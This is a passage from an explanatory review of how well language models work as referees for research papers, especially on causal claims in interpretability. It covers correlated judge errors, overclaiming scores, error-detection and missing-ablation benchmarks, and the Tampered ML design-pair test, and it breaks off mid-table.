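Running the seven models, plus an eighth that finished only 166 of the 186 claims, cost about $139. At that price it is easy to run several models and compare their labels, but Joshi and colleagues warn against trusting a label because the models agree on it, and they call their comparison a consistency check. The models had all trained on interpretability papers, so they may share the same misreadings. They also used the same codebook. If it classifies "encodes" as rung 3, the models will tend to label it that way even when an author meant something weaker. Independent expert labels for the 186 claims would show how often the models were right. Humans did adjudicate about 25 calibration claims, but the appendix doesn't report how well the models matched their decisions.

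Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors on a different task, where models judge which of two chatbot responses is better and there are trusted answers to compare with. If $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar{\rho}$ between their errors, they carry about as much information as this many independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

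The errors of ten judges built from small open-weight models had a correlation of 0.206, which made the ten equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their average accuracy was 92%, and a majority vote among them was right 93.3% of the time.

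Choosing models from different companies may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation among frontier models from different providers (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find a higher correlation among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models, so the correlation could increase as models improve. Nobody can calculate the effective number of judges for the seven interpretability annotators, because that requires knowing which of their answers were wrong.

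A consensus among models can also differ from a human's reading. *CausalVerify* (2026) compared four models' consensus on the direction of an effect in 21 economics papers with the labels of one human who hadn't seen the models' answers. They matched on 10 papers. In 9 of the 11 mismatches, the consensus was "unclear" and the human had given a definite answer. With only one human, it's hard to know who was right.

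Some of the disagreement may come from the task rather than the models. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models and three human coders. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with each other, and both groups tended to split on the same texts. When the researchers clarified a vague codebook, agreement rose among the humans and between humans and models. "Encodes" is also vague, so a better codebook could probably get the seven models to agree more often, though they might then all agree on a reading that the author would reject.

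### Strong wording and bad science

Joshi and colleagues say that the gap measures "surface-level interpretive risk", meaning what someone who skims the abstract could wrongly conclude, and they don't treat it as evidence that the research is unreliable. Researchers often write "encodes" when they mean "is decodable from", and "the circuit" can just be a name for the circuit they found. One calibration paper claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm, which went beyond its method on the codebook's scale, but several other groups have since replicated the paper's findings.

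To see how much such conventions matter, Joshi and colleagues stopped counting a gap in 12 claims where it rested only on a definite article or a conventional verb. The share of claims with a gap fell from 53.5% to 47.0%. A more generous reading could lower it further. Their checklist for authors places "X encodes Y" under association, and on that reading the probe claim in the first row of the table has no gap. The checklist also counts interchange interventions as counterfactual evidence, while the codebook puts them on rung 2. Since one team classified the same phrase and the same method in two ways within one appendix, it is not very surprising that seven models disagree.

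Overclaiming can also be defined as wording that is stronger than the evidence. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao et al., 2026) applied this definition to machine learning papers in general. Eight models scored more than 10,000 claims from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), both with and without the paper's peer reviews. On a sample of 30 claims, the scores agreed fairly well with those of two PhD-level raters (alpha 0.62).

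They also took a claim from one paper on sentence representations and reworded it while keeping the evidence fixed. A fine-tuned Qwen model scored the different versions:

- 0.85 for "we formally prove" that embeddings converge at the origin
- 0.6 for a "consistent inward movement" that "clarifies" parts of the space
- 0.2 for finding that the space is "directed towards the origin during training"
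- 0.1 for observations that "suggest" that this movement is one of several dynamics

This is decent evidence that a model can respond to the strength of a claim, but it comes from only one paper, and "formally prove" is easy to catch in a paper without a proof. On the main test, the best models without fine-tuning, GPT-5-mini and Ovis2-34B, reached a concordance of 0.49 with the reference scores, where 1 would be perfect. The reference scores were averages of model judgements, so the concordance again partly measures agreement between models. James and colleagues advise treating a high score as a reason for a human to look more closely, not as grounds for rejection.

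Cautious wording lowered the score in this case study, but hedges don't count under the rung codebook. So a paper full of "may" and "suggests" could do well with one referee and badly with another, even if both followed their instructions.

### How human coders do

Humans also find this difficult. In the thirty-paper audit by Lin and Liu, the two human coders worked independently, so their labels can be compared. On whether the authors disclosed their identification assumptions, the coders gave the same label to 57% of the papers. The published figures imply that they would have matched on about 42% by chance, so Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was

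$$\kappa = \frac{0.57 - 0.42}{1 - 0.42} \approx 0.26$$

The coders also judged whether authors offered a validation metric, such as faithfulness, in place of an argument for identification. They agreed on 77% of the papers (kappa 0.43). If every disagreement is resolved in the authors' favour, 19 of the 30 papers made this substitution. Under a more permissive rule, 26 did. When another human coder labelled the same records, kappa with the earlier strict labels was only 0.08 for disclosure and 0.25 for substitution.

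The coders did agree that none of the papers had a dedicated assumptions section, but that is a much easier thing to agree on.

Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement on disclosure supports their case, because it shows that papers don't state their assumptions clearly enough for readers to recognise them. That may be part of the reason, but the coders were also guessing papers' contents from their abstracts, and the rubric didn't specify whether an informal remark about limitations counts as partial disclosure. In the smaller audit of main texts, five of the ten papers treated a validation metric as causal support, and three more partly did. The remaining two kept validation and identification apart, and both were mainly about how such methods fail.

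The models had full papers, a detailed codebook and worked examples, and they were answering a different question, so the difference between 0.56 and 0.26 doesn't show that models are better at this than people.

Health research has a more thorough human precedent. For *Causal language and strength of inference in academic and media articles shared*, Haber, Smith and colleagues (2018) recruited 21 reviewers trained in causal inference to assess 50 widely shared studies. Two reviewers assessed each study independently and a third arbitrated. They considered confounders, missing data, statistical methods and generalisability to rate the strength of the causal inference, and then judged the language. They found the wording too strong in 34% of the studies and rated the causal inference low or very low in 70%, so at least 36% had weak causal evidence but did not overstate it.

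The rung codebook grades only a study's type of method, but Haber and colleagues also graded the individual study. A model referee for interpretability would have to do the same and look for the failures that a gap score can't detect.

### Asking authors to do some of the work

Both groups of interpretability researchers would like authors to make the comparison themselves. The seven-item checklist from Joshi and colleagues covers the estimand, the two rungs, the comparison between them, the alternative explanations authors haven't ruled out, what they varied to test robustness, and where the claim stops applying. For the sentiment probe, an author might write that it could be picking up text length, that the result held across random seeds, and that the claim covers only English film reviews.

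Lin and Liu propose a disclosure protocol that asks for more:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or associational.
2. If it is causal, name the identification strategy.
3. List the identification assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, give a test, a sensitivity analysis, or a finding that would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions failed.

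Under the protocol, the paper on the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small would have had to state the patching assumptions described earlier and test two of them: that the circuit contains every pathway for the task, and that patching doesn't activate parallel circuits. Makelov and colleagues later raised the problem of parallel pathways, but a reviewer could have asked about it from the start.

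The protocol applies only to causal claims, so authors can avoid it by dropping causal vocabulary. This would often be an improvement, as long as readers don't interpret the descriptive version causally anyway.

A more serious objection is that such sections will become boilerplate. Lin and Liu discuss this and propose giving reviewers guidance on telling substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones. I don't find this very reassuring, because their own coders could hardly agree on what counted as disclosure. They also provide templates for authors to copy into their methods sections, which makes it easier to fill the section without thinking. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for the field to develop shared guidelines, but raises the worry that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. It describes two peer-reviewed papers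 that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper later showed that both were partly right but that their methods made them impossible to compare. Researchers could probably have filled in a checklist honestly for each of the first two papers without anyone noticing the conflict.

Model referees may be especially prone to accept boilerplate, because they are most reliable at checking whether something is present. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors in Evaluating STROBE* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on 17 rheumatology papers, using a standard reporting checklist. The models agreed completely with human reviewers on basic formatting items, but less on complex ones.

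Still, written assumptions give a model something to check. Economists who use difference-in-differences compare how an outcome changes in a group affected by a policy and in one that isn't, and they usually argue that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the policy. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*, built a GPT-4o system that checks the evidence for such assumptions. They planted 11 flaws, one at a time, in a short made-up study. The system found eight and raised no false alarm on the clean version, while a keyword search found two. In the three cases the system missed, they had deleted the supporting evidence, so its search step found nothing relevant and it declined to judge. GPT-4o caught all 11 when it was given the whole text and a separate question about each assumption.

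The system had more difficulty with real papers. On five of them, it completed 33 assessments and gave a higher risk rating than the human label in 25. Zhang and colleagues removed most of this excess with a correction rule, but they had derived the rule from the same papers, and agreement with the human labels stayed low even after the correction. A referee this severe would make real problems hard to find among its other warnings, even if every author wrote a careful assumptions section.

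## Do models find the errors in a full paper?

To measure how well models find errors other than overstated wording, researchers need papers whose errors they already know. Some collect papers whose authors have admitted a mistake, and others plant errors in papers that seem sound. They can then measure the share of known errors that a model finds (recall) and the share of the problems it reports that are known errors (precision). The main tests of this kind cover machine learning in general and other sciences, not interpretability in particular.

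### Real errors

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a benchmark of 91 errors in 83 recent papers from ten fields. The errors come from preprints that their authors withdrew and from PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers. SPOT includes only errors that the paper's authors acknowledged and that a reader could see in the paper itself. Fifty-nine of the errors led to corrections and 32 to retractions.

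Each model was given a paper's text and figures and asked to list every error with its location. An answer counted as a hit if it gave the location of a known error and GPT-4.1 judged that it described that error. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 21.1% recall and 6.1% precision, which works out to roughly 19 of the 91 errors among some 315 reported problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro was second, with 10.1% recall, and several models found almost nothing. Given four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures.

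SPOT counts every report that doesn't match a listed error as false, so its precision is not the share of criticisms that are true, as *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out. But experts who checked the unmatched reports on a handful of papers for Son and colleagues found only one real error, a surface area in the wrong units. A typical false report, from o3, was that a chemistry paper contradicted itself because the best acid concentration was 0.006–0.016 M but the experiments used 0.2 M. The first figure was for the final mixture and the second for the acid before mixing.

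### Planted errors

Real errors are slow to collect and verify, so most later tests plant errors instead. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to pick out a main claim from a 2025 machine learning conference paper and then alter the text so that the claim no longer held up. One of the papers was about reviewers who collude by bidding to review each other's work. A bid originally doubled the score used to assign reviewers to papers. The alteration made it add only 0.1, which is probably too little to give the colluders the success that the paper reports.

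Each model could return up to ten suspect passages, ranked by seriousness. It scored a hit if any of them overlapped with a passage the error affected, even if its explanation was wrong. GPT 5 did best, with hits on 39.1% of the 713 errors, but its top-ranked passage was a hit for only 9.0%. In the collusion paper, Grok 4 listed the altered formula sixth and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed it.

These scores are low partly by design. Xi and colleagues discarded an error if the model that planted it could find it again, and also discarded others that looked easy. Only about 5% of the errors GPT 5 planted entered the pool for the benchmark. This filtering tended to remove direct contradictions, among other kinds of error.

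Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, planted 1,164 contradictions across 257 AI papers. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro map each paper as a graph of claims, evidence and methods, and then altered one item at a time. Their own reviewing system, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4, caught more than 70% of the contradictions in a paper's main claims, and fewer the further the altered item was from a main claim. A contradiction counted as caught if any of four reviews mentioned it.

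Some of these contradictions may have been easy to spot from the prose alone, since human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 didn't fit the surrounding sentences. When Teo and colleagues ran the system on real withdrawn papers, it identified the stated reason for withdrawal in only 16.1% of cases, or 26.1% when similar concerns also counted. Most of those papers were in theoretical maths and physics, while the system was designed for machine learning, and some of the stated reasons were vague. Even so, the gap is a reason to be cautious about using high scores on planted errors to predict performance on real ones.

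The highest scores come from tests of newer models. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints. The errors were misreported citations, wrong numbers, wrong maths, and general issues such as an abstract that contradicts the body. Each type came in subtle, clear and blatant versions. Three models from different companies voted on whether a review had caught each error.

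With detailed checking instructions, GPT-5.5 found 81.1% of the errors in the machine learning papers, including 91.1% of the mathematical and numerical ones, 84.4% of the general issues and 57.8% of the citation errors. In astrophysics it found 61.3%, largely because it caught only 18.2% of the citation errors. Zubeldia and colleagues think models know the machine learning literature better. Their own system, Skepthical, combines several models and looks up the cited papers. It found the most errors in astrophysics, 70.6%. The strongest systems found 57–73% of the subtle errors.

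*Tampered ML* (2026) also tested a detector from PaperAudit-Bench, a January 2026 benchmark that it describes as testing structured error detection in long machine learning papers with planted errors. The detector, which runs on the small open-weight model Qwen3-14B, found 2.8% of the errors in machine learning and 2.3% in astrophysics, far fewer than GPT-5.5 found with a one-sentence prompt. So specialised training on reviewing seems to be a poor substitute for a stronger model.

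Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, covered eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of their planted errors when it read the whole paper with a single prompt. It caught 71.6% inside OpenAIReview, a system that goes through a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary. The second figure breaks down as follows:

- 85.2% of errors in experimental design or analysis, such as reversed causality, misread results and p-hacking (trying analyses until one looks significant)
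- 83.3% of false claims
- 70.0% of errors in reasoning
- 47.3% of small edits to formulas and numbers

The last figure may slightly understate the model's performance. In a manual check of 40 planted errors, seven were ambiguous or not errors, and most of those seven were changed numbers and empirical claims.

### How far models have come since 2025

| Test | Errors | What counts as a hit | Best recall |
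|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 91 real errors, ten fields | Right location, same error | o3, 21.1% |
| Xi and colleagues | 713 planted, machine learning | Right passage among up to ten | GPT 5, 39.1% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Planted, eight fields | Right passage, same error | GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview, 71.6% |
| Teo and colleagues | 1,164 planted contradictions, AI | Any of four reviews mentions it | Claude Sonnet 4 system, over 70% for main claims |
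| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180 planted, machine learning | Review mentions the error | GPT-5.5 with instructions, 81.1% |

The papers, errors and scoring all differ across this table, so its figures don't show a rise from 21% to 81%. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 isn't from a newer generation than GPT 5, but it scored much higher on contradictions than GPT 5 did on errors filtered to keep the difficult ones.

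Comparing models on the same errors is more informative. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*. GPT-5.5 caught more than GPT-5.4 (66, or 71 with more reasoning, against 60), but Claude Opus 4.8 caught fewer than the older Opus 4.6 (52 against 59). Litvak warns against reading much into gaps of a few errors. His first attempt is better evidence of progress. The models found the simple mistakes he inserted so easily that he had to start deleting information instead. The seven errors that no system caught were all deletions.

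So the best models can now find most planted errors that consist of a wrong number, a wrong formula or a statement that conflicts with another part of the paper. The evidence for real errors is weaker. Teo and colleagues' result on withdrawn papers came from a 2025 model, and we would need to rerun SPOT to find out how much better current models do.

### Asking for errors and asking for a review

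Most of these tests told the model to look for problems. A journal or conference is more likely to ask for a review, and a model's review can fail to reflect a serious flaw. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, altered 133 accepted AI papers to make their reasoning faulty. In some, they turned a correlational finding into a causal one or reversed the direction of a causal claim. In others, they added a result that no experiment supported or weakened a result so that the conclusion no longer followed. For comparison, they made harmless changes, such as switching between British and American spelling.

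They then collected reviews from twelve setups, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Phi-4 with simple prompts as well as purpose-built reviewing systems. They checked whether the edits made reviews discuss soundness more, made them less positive or lowered their scores. On all three measures, the harmful edits had no significantly greater effect than the harmless ones. As a control, they took existing reviews, added a comment about the planted flaw and lowered the score. The same analysis easily detected that change.

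Some reviews may still have mentioned a flaw, because Dycke and Gurevych measured average changes. Reviews also varied a lot even when the edit was harmless. The old and new reviews then shared only 27–57% of all the points they made between them, depending on the system. One extra comment could be hard to detect amid that variation, though it would stand out in the control reviews, which were paraphrases of a single original. But someone who uses a model as a gate will probably look at the score, and the flaws didn't reliably lower it.

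One explanation is that a review has limited space and usually covers novelty, clarity and significance as well as soundness. Dycke and Gurevych note that limited novelty might overshadow a flaw in the method. Nguyen and colleagues found that two systems that return only 5–10 high-priority comments per paper mostly caught fewer planted errors than a model with one simple prompt. Xi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws in 13 papers when asked to review them but did better when asked to find errors. They also cite evidence that people judge each criterion less well when they judge several at once.

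Zubeldia and colleagues compared a one-sentence prompt asking for a referee report with 978 lines of instructions for checking citations, numbers, maths and general issues. The table shows the share of planted errors that each model found.

| Model | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, instructions | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.9% | 72.2% | 36.7% | 53.3% |
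| GPT-5.5 | 63.9% | 81.1% | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1% | 51.1% | 11.9% | 37.3% |

The instructions helped Claude most where they gave it something definite to check. On the machine learning papers, its recall rose from 13.3% to 57.8% for citations and from 40.0% to 77.8% for maths, but only from 66.7% to 68.9% for general issues. Longer instructions weren't always better, since a concise version raised GPT-5.5's recall to 68.9% in astrophysics.

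For causal claims, this suggests telling the model which checks to make, such as whether the authors patched in both directions. But the 978 lines were not about causal inference, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

### False alarms

A referee can raise its recall by commenting indiscriminately. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 without extra reasoning caught 66 planted errors but made 704 comments on ten papers, so an author would have had about 70 to read. Some of the comments that didn't match a planted error may have been right, since the original papers had problems of their own, but Litvak didn't check those comments.

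Zubeldia and colleagues did check for false alarms, by running each system on copies of the papers with no planted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false. With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 raised 131 flags on the 15 machine learning papers, and 12 of them (9%) were false. With the instructions, it raised only 69 flags, and the number of false ones fell to 9, but their share rose to 13%.

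For a gate, the number of sound papers that would get at least one false flag matters more. The published rate doesn't show this, since the 12 false flags could have fallen on 12 of the 15 papers or all on one. The rate also omits many debatable criticisms, because GPT-4.1 first removed flags that were tentative or open to interpretation. A complaint such as "another component might explain this effect" could easily have been removed at that step.

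Among the remaining flags, those about maths were the least reliable. For the frontier systems, 30% of the maths flags in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning were false, compared with 3% of the flags about general issues. A checker can often disprove a complaint about maths, but complaints about interpretation are harder to disprove, so the true rate for general issues may be higher than 3%.

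Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview, running on Claude Opus 4.6, online and collected 407 positive and 283 negative votes from users on its comments. A model classified the likely reasons for the negative votes, attributing 39% to false alarms and 17% to nitpicks. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments, so we can't infer an overall false alarm rate from these votes.

### Would the same models catch a bad causal inference?

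If someone plants an error by changing the earlier example's patching score from 0.8 to 0.3 in a table, the text will still have 0.8, and a model can catch the error by comparing the two. But if nobody has tampered with the paper and the patch worked through a dormant path, every number is correct and the passages are consistent with each other. To object, a referee has to know that patches can work this way and notice that the authors didn't test for it.

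Most of the errors in these benchmarks are more like the changed table. In SPOT, only 2 of the 91 errors concern the experimental setup, the category that includes missing controls. Zubeldia and colleagues excluded missing controls and the adequacy of experiments because such questions are hard to quantify and generally have no clear right answer to score against, so their 81.1% is little evidence of whether GPT-5.5 would notice that an experiment can't support its conclusion.

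The errors in Xi and colleagues' study come closer, since the models that planted them classed about half as concerning a paper's assumptions. But a model gets credit for pointing to the right passage. In an interpretability paper, it could flag the paragraph on ablation because the sample looked small, and get credit even if the real problem was a backup head.

Nguyen and colleagues' 85.2% for experimental errors is more encouraging, particularly because the category includes reversed causality. However, they altered individual passages, so the rest of the paper may still have given the original direction of the effect. An author who is mistaken about the direction will usually get it wrong throughout the paper.

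Dycke and Gurevych also reversed causal claims and changed the related passages to match. Their model reviewers didn't react, perhaps because the models were older or because they had been asked for a review rather than a search for errors. Running current models on the same altered papers, with an instruction to look for errors, would help to separate these explanations. It would mostly test whether models notice that a claim no longer fits the reported results, because the experiments would be unchanged.

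## Do models notice missing ablations, baselines and controls?

When a paper leaves out an experiment, every sentence in it can still be true, so a referee can't find the omission by comparing one passage with another. Omissions are also harder to score than errors. Someone who plants a wrong number knows what the referee should find, but every paper omits an unlimited number of experiments, most of which wouldn't matter. To decide which omissions count, researchers usually rely on what human reviewers asked for.

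### Guessing the missing ablation study

*AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) tests models on two tasks about ablation studies, not component ablation. Its papers come from machine learning in general.

For the reviewer task, they used submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. They searched about 89,100 reviews for the string "ablat", used GPT-4o to pick out those that requested a specific missing ablation, and sampled 350 of the papers. For the author task, they took 83 published papers and cut everything after the method section, so the model had to work out which ablations the authors ran.

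A panel of three models decides by majority vote whether a proposal matches the answer key. On the author task, a proposal must target the same component and make a compatible change. For example, if the original ablation replaced a component with a simpler one, a proposal to remove it doesn't count. On the reviewer task, targeting the same component is enough unless the reviewer specified the change. The panel agreed only moderately with human labels (kappa 0.66 on the author task and 0.57 on the reviewer task), so the scores are approximate. *AbGen* (2025), an earlier benchmark of ablation design, also found that automated scores diverged from human assessments.

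| | Author task | Reviewer task |
|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | The paper up to its method section | The whole submission |
| Answer key | Ablations the authors ran | Ablations the reviewers requested |
| Proposals per paper | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4, recall | 52% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4, precision | 35% | 31% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B, recall | 48% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, recall | 33% | 32% |

GPT-5.4, the newest model Abramovich and Chechik tested, performed best, with an average recall of 45% across the two tasks. It did no better as an agent that could open files and work in several steps (44%).

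They followed up on 50 of the papers to check that the reviewers' requests were worth matching. In 41, the authors accepted the suggested ablations as valid and added them in their reply or a later revision. This shows the requests were reasonable, but authors who want their paper accepted will usually run any feasible experiment a reviewer requests, whether or not it bears on the main claim.

The models' low scores on the author task were seldom due to good ideas that the authors had missed. Of the 105 ablations that GPT-5.4 proposed for a development set, 58 matched the authors' own, 7 others were valuable, and 40 were neither. Ten PhD students in machine learning also beat GPT-5.4 on this task, with an F1 score (which balances precision and recall) of 0.66 against 0.43. The comparison somewhat favors the students, because Abramovich and Chechik excluded five others who hadn't understood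 the task or the paper. The students could also stop when they ran out of good ideas, while models tended to propose a fixed number.

On the reviewer task, GPT-5.4 found 39% of the requested ablations in rejected papers and 32% in accepted ones. Abramovich and Chechik think gaps are easier to spot in weaker papers. If so, a model referee would help least with careful papers that lack one important control.

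### What the models propose instead

Models were better at proposing to remove a component than to replace it with a sensible alternative. When they suggested changes, they often proposed hyperparameter sweeps, which vary settings such as the batch size without testing the idea behind the method.

One ICLR submission was about membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a given example was in a model's training data. Its author improved the attack with two changes and reported results for the two combined. Llama 3.1 proposed testing each change on its own, which would show where the improvement came from. Qwen 3.5 proposed varying the number of examples attacked and how often the attack measures accuracy. Llama's proposals were more useful, but no reviewer had made them, so they didn't match the answer key. But Llama's advantage over Qwen on this task may not reflect more careful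 reading, because Llama often ignored ablations already in a paper. For one submission, both models asked for an experiment that the paper already included.

Another submission, this one about interpretability, reports that sparse autoencoders trained on SDXL Turbo, an image generator, learned interpretable features with causal effects on the images. Llama suggested changing the autoencoder's number of layers and its activation function. Qwen suggested training it on other activations, and varying the number of features and how many are active at once. Neither suggested running the same analysis on a copy of SDXL Turbo with random weights, although Heap and colleagues had obtained similar interpretability scores for trained and random language models. The prompt was for ablations, and a model might not count a random baseline as one. Still, the suggestions would mostly help someone build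 a better autoencoder, and wouldn't test whether the features reflect anything the image generator had learned.

### Omissions with a known answer

Researchers can test whether a model notices a missing experiment without relying on reviewers by deleting one from a finished paper. In *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to introduce a specific weakness into each of 500 papers on language processing, for example by removing a key baseline or an ablation study. Human annotators checked that the edited text still read well and that the weakness was the most serious one of its kind in the paper. The tested model then has to name the weakness, with a hint about where to look, such as "experimental design". Models gave more concrete feedback when they could look up related papers. This makes sense because a missing baseline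 is often a method published in another paper.

*Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) includes a case in which the agent also has the experiment logs. The agent plays a co-author doing a final check of a paper 18 hours before the deadline. The paper's method has three components, each of which can be on or off, so there are eight possible configurations. The folder contains 150 logs, and the paper averages 25 runs per configuration, so the logs cover only six of the eight. The agent has to find the two missing configurations and judge whether the authors were cherry-picking.

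| | B off, C off | B off, C on | B on, C off | B on, C on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A off | 0.601 | 0.679 | absent | absent |
| A on | 0.780 | 0.856 | 0.902 | 0.981 |

The paper concludes that A is the most important component and that removing it lowers accuracy "across all configurations". With B off, A does add about 0.18, while B adds only about 0.12 on top of A. But the table doesn't show what B does without A. If B alone reached 0.88, it would add 0.28, and adding A to it would raise accuracy by only 0.02. The two redundant attention heads described earlier pose the same problem.

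The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7, passed 68.3% of the 82 tasks in the suite and 64.7% of those in the same category as this one. These averages cover many skills, so they are weak evidence about finding omitted runs. The audit is also easier than refereeing in one respect, because the agent knows there should be eight configurations and can count them. Interpretability papers don't come with a complete list of the experiments they should contain.

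### Asking for more and asking for the right control

Even without such a list, models often complain about missing experiments. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 ICLR submissions. They grouped the weaknesses raised by the models and the human reviewers into 14 themes. Weak comparison with baselines was especially common in the models' reviews, while the human reviewers more often raised computing costs. Missing ablations fell under a separate theme that also included requests for hyperparameter sweeps.

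So current models don't need to be prompted to look for baselines. But a request for more baselines is safe to make about almost any machine learning paper, and the study counted only how often each theme came up. It did not check whether the complaints were right or whether the requested baselines would have changed anything.

Some evidence suggests that authors would accept many of a model's comments, but that fewer of those comments raise the most important points. In *GoodPoint*, Mun, Jung and colleagues (2026) sampled five of GPT-5.2's comments on each ICLR paper. After filtering for quality, they used a model trained on real author replies to predict which comments authors would agree with and act on. It predicted this for 45.8% of the comments, but only 13.0% matched a point that several human reviewers had raised and the authors had accepted. The first figure is only a prediction,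 and both cover comments of every kind, not just those about missing ablations, baselines or controls.

Vague requests are easy to recognise. In an example in *PeerCheck* (2026), an ordinary model review suggested more multilingual datasets and a privacy analysis, suggestions the study describes as neutral and general. The rating form in *RbtAct* (2026) contrasts a call for "more analysis and comparisons" with a comment that names the control, the section and the number of random seeds. The better comment also includes an instruction to tone down the claim of a large improvement if the gain stays below 0.5. This instruction is the most useful part because it connects the result of the experiment to the wording of the claim. The same comment's request for batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128 is also specific, but it might not affect the conclusion.

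As an illustration, imagine a paper claiming that six attention heads are the circuit for some task. The authors ablate all the other heads, and the network keeps 95% of its performance. They don't report what happens with any other set of six. A model referee might write either of these comments:

- "The evaluation is limited. The authors should add stronger baselines and test more models and datasets."
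- "Please draw 200 random sets of six heads, ablate everything else in the same way, and report how many keep at least 95% of the performance. If many do, the paper shows that these heads are sufficient, but not that they are *the* circuit."

The authors could spend a month addressing the first comment and leave the claim as uncertain as before. Addressing the second would take only 200 more evaluations of the same network, and the results could overturn the claim.

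*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) includes this comparison for a network that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. Its six-head circuit scored 0.953, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 200 random sets of six heads averaged 0.869, and eight of them did at least as well as the circuit. The network has 16 heads, which gives 8,008 possible sets of six, and at that rate about 320 would match or beat the circuit. The 0.953 would probably have impressed readers more without this comparison. The study concludes that the network is somewhat redundant, and it defends the circuit partly because its heads have a clear interpretation that random sets generally lack.

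*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a general version of this check. Researchers apply their whole method to randomised networks, score each explanation it produces, and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random scores at least as good as the real one}}{1 + \text{number of random scores}}$$

For the random head sets above, the same formula gives 9/201 ≈ 0.045. That figure would be too low for a circuit that researchers found by searching for a high score, because the best of 25 random sets would, on average, also land at about the 96th percentile. Applying the whole method to randomised networks corrects for this, because it repeats the same search in each network.

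A referee who asks for a random control can still ask for the wrong kind or for too few draws. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), ablating one random set of heads in Pythia 1B moved the outcome from about 4% to 36%, but eight other random sets gave an average of 8%, so relying on that one set would have been badly misleading. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) found that editing a direction in Llama-3.2-3B had a substantial effect, which held up against random directions with matching geometry. The study then repeated the procedure for finding the direction with shuffled labels, so that the result could no longer reflect the concept. Edits of similar size along these new directions reproduced most of the effect, which a referee who asked only for "a random-direction control" would have missed.

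None of the benchmarks above scores whether a model identifies the control that could overturn a claim. Xu and colleagues' deletion method would work for this. One could remove the random-set comparison from the particle-physics paper, along with every passage that mentions it, and check whether a model identifies the comparison as missing.

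## Can models tell a sound experiment from a subtly flawed one?

A paper can include every baseline and control a reviewer would expect and still fail because of one design choice, such as tuning its own method for longer than the competing ones. If the paper reports that choice, nothing is missing from the text, and the referee only has to recognise how the choice affects the conclusion. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues built *Tampered ML* to measure this kind of judgement. It contains 1,858 pairs of experiment designs from machine learning in general. One design in each pair follows a published paper, and the other is a copy with one added flaw. A model has to say which is more sound.

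### Making the flawed copy

The designs come from 981 papers that three leading machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) chose as orals or spotlights between 2024 and 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted the facts about one central experiment from each paper, marking anything the paper didn't state as unspecified. These facts became a proposal, typically of about 1,050 words. Opus 4.6 then planned a flaw and edited it into a copy of the proposal. The median edit changed 2.0% of the text, or about 21 words.

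Claude models then checked each pair, and Ebadian and colleagues discarded it if it still failed after one repair. The checks on the flawed copy were:

- The changed detail differs from what the paper's authors did, including in their other experiments.
- People following the two designs would run different experiments.
- A reader can detect the flaw without the paper.
- Nothing in the wording gives the edit away.

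Finally, they removed pairs that some models got right whichever design came first, so scores on the remaining pairs are lower than they would be on all the valid ones. The filter wasn't extreme, though, since three strong models all still solve 963 of the 1,858 remaining pairs.

The flaws fall into eight types, including these six:

| Flaw | What the edit does |
|---|---|
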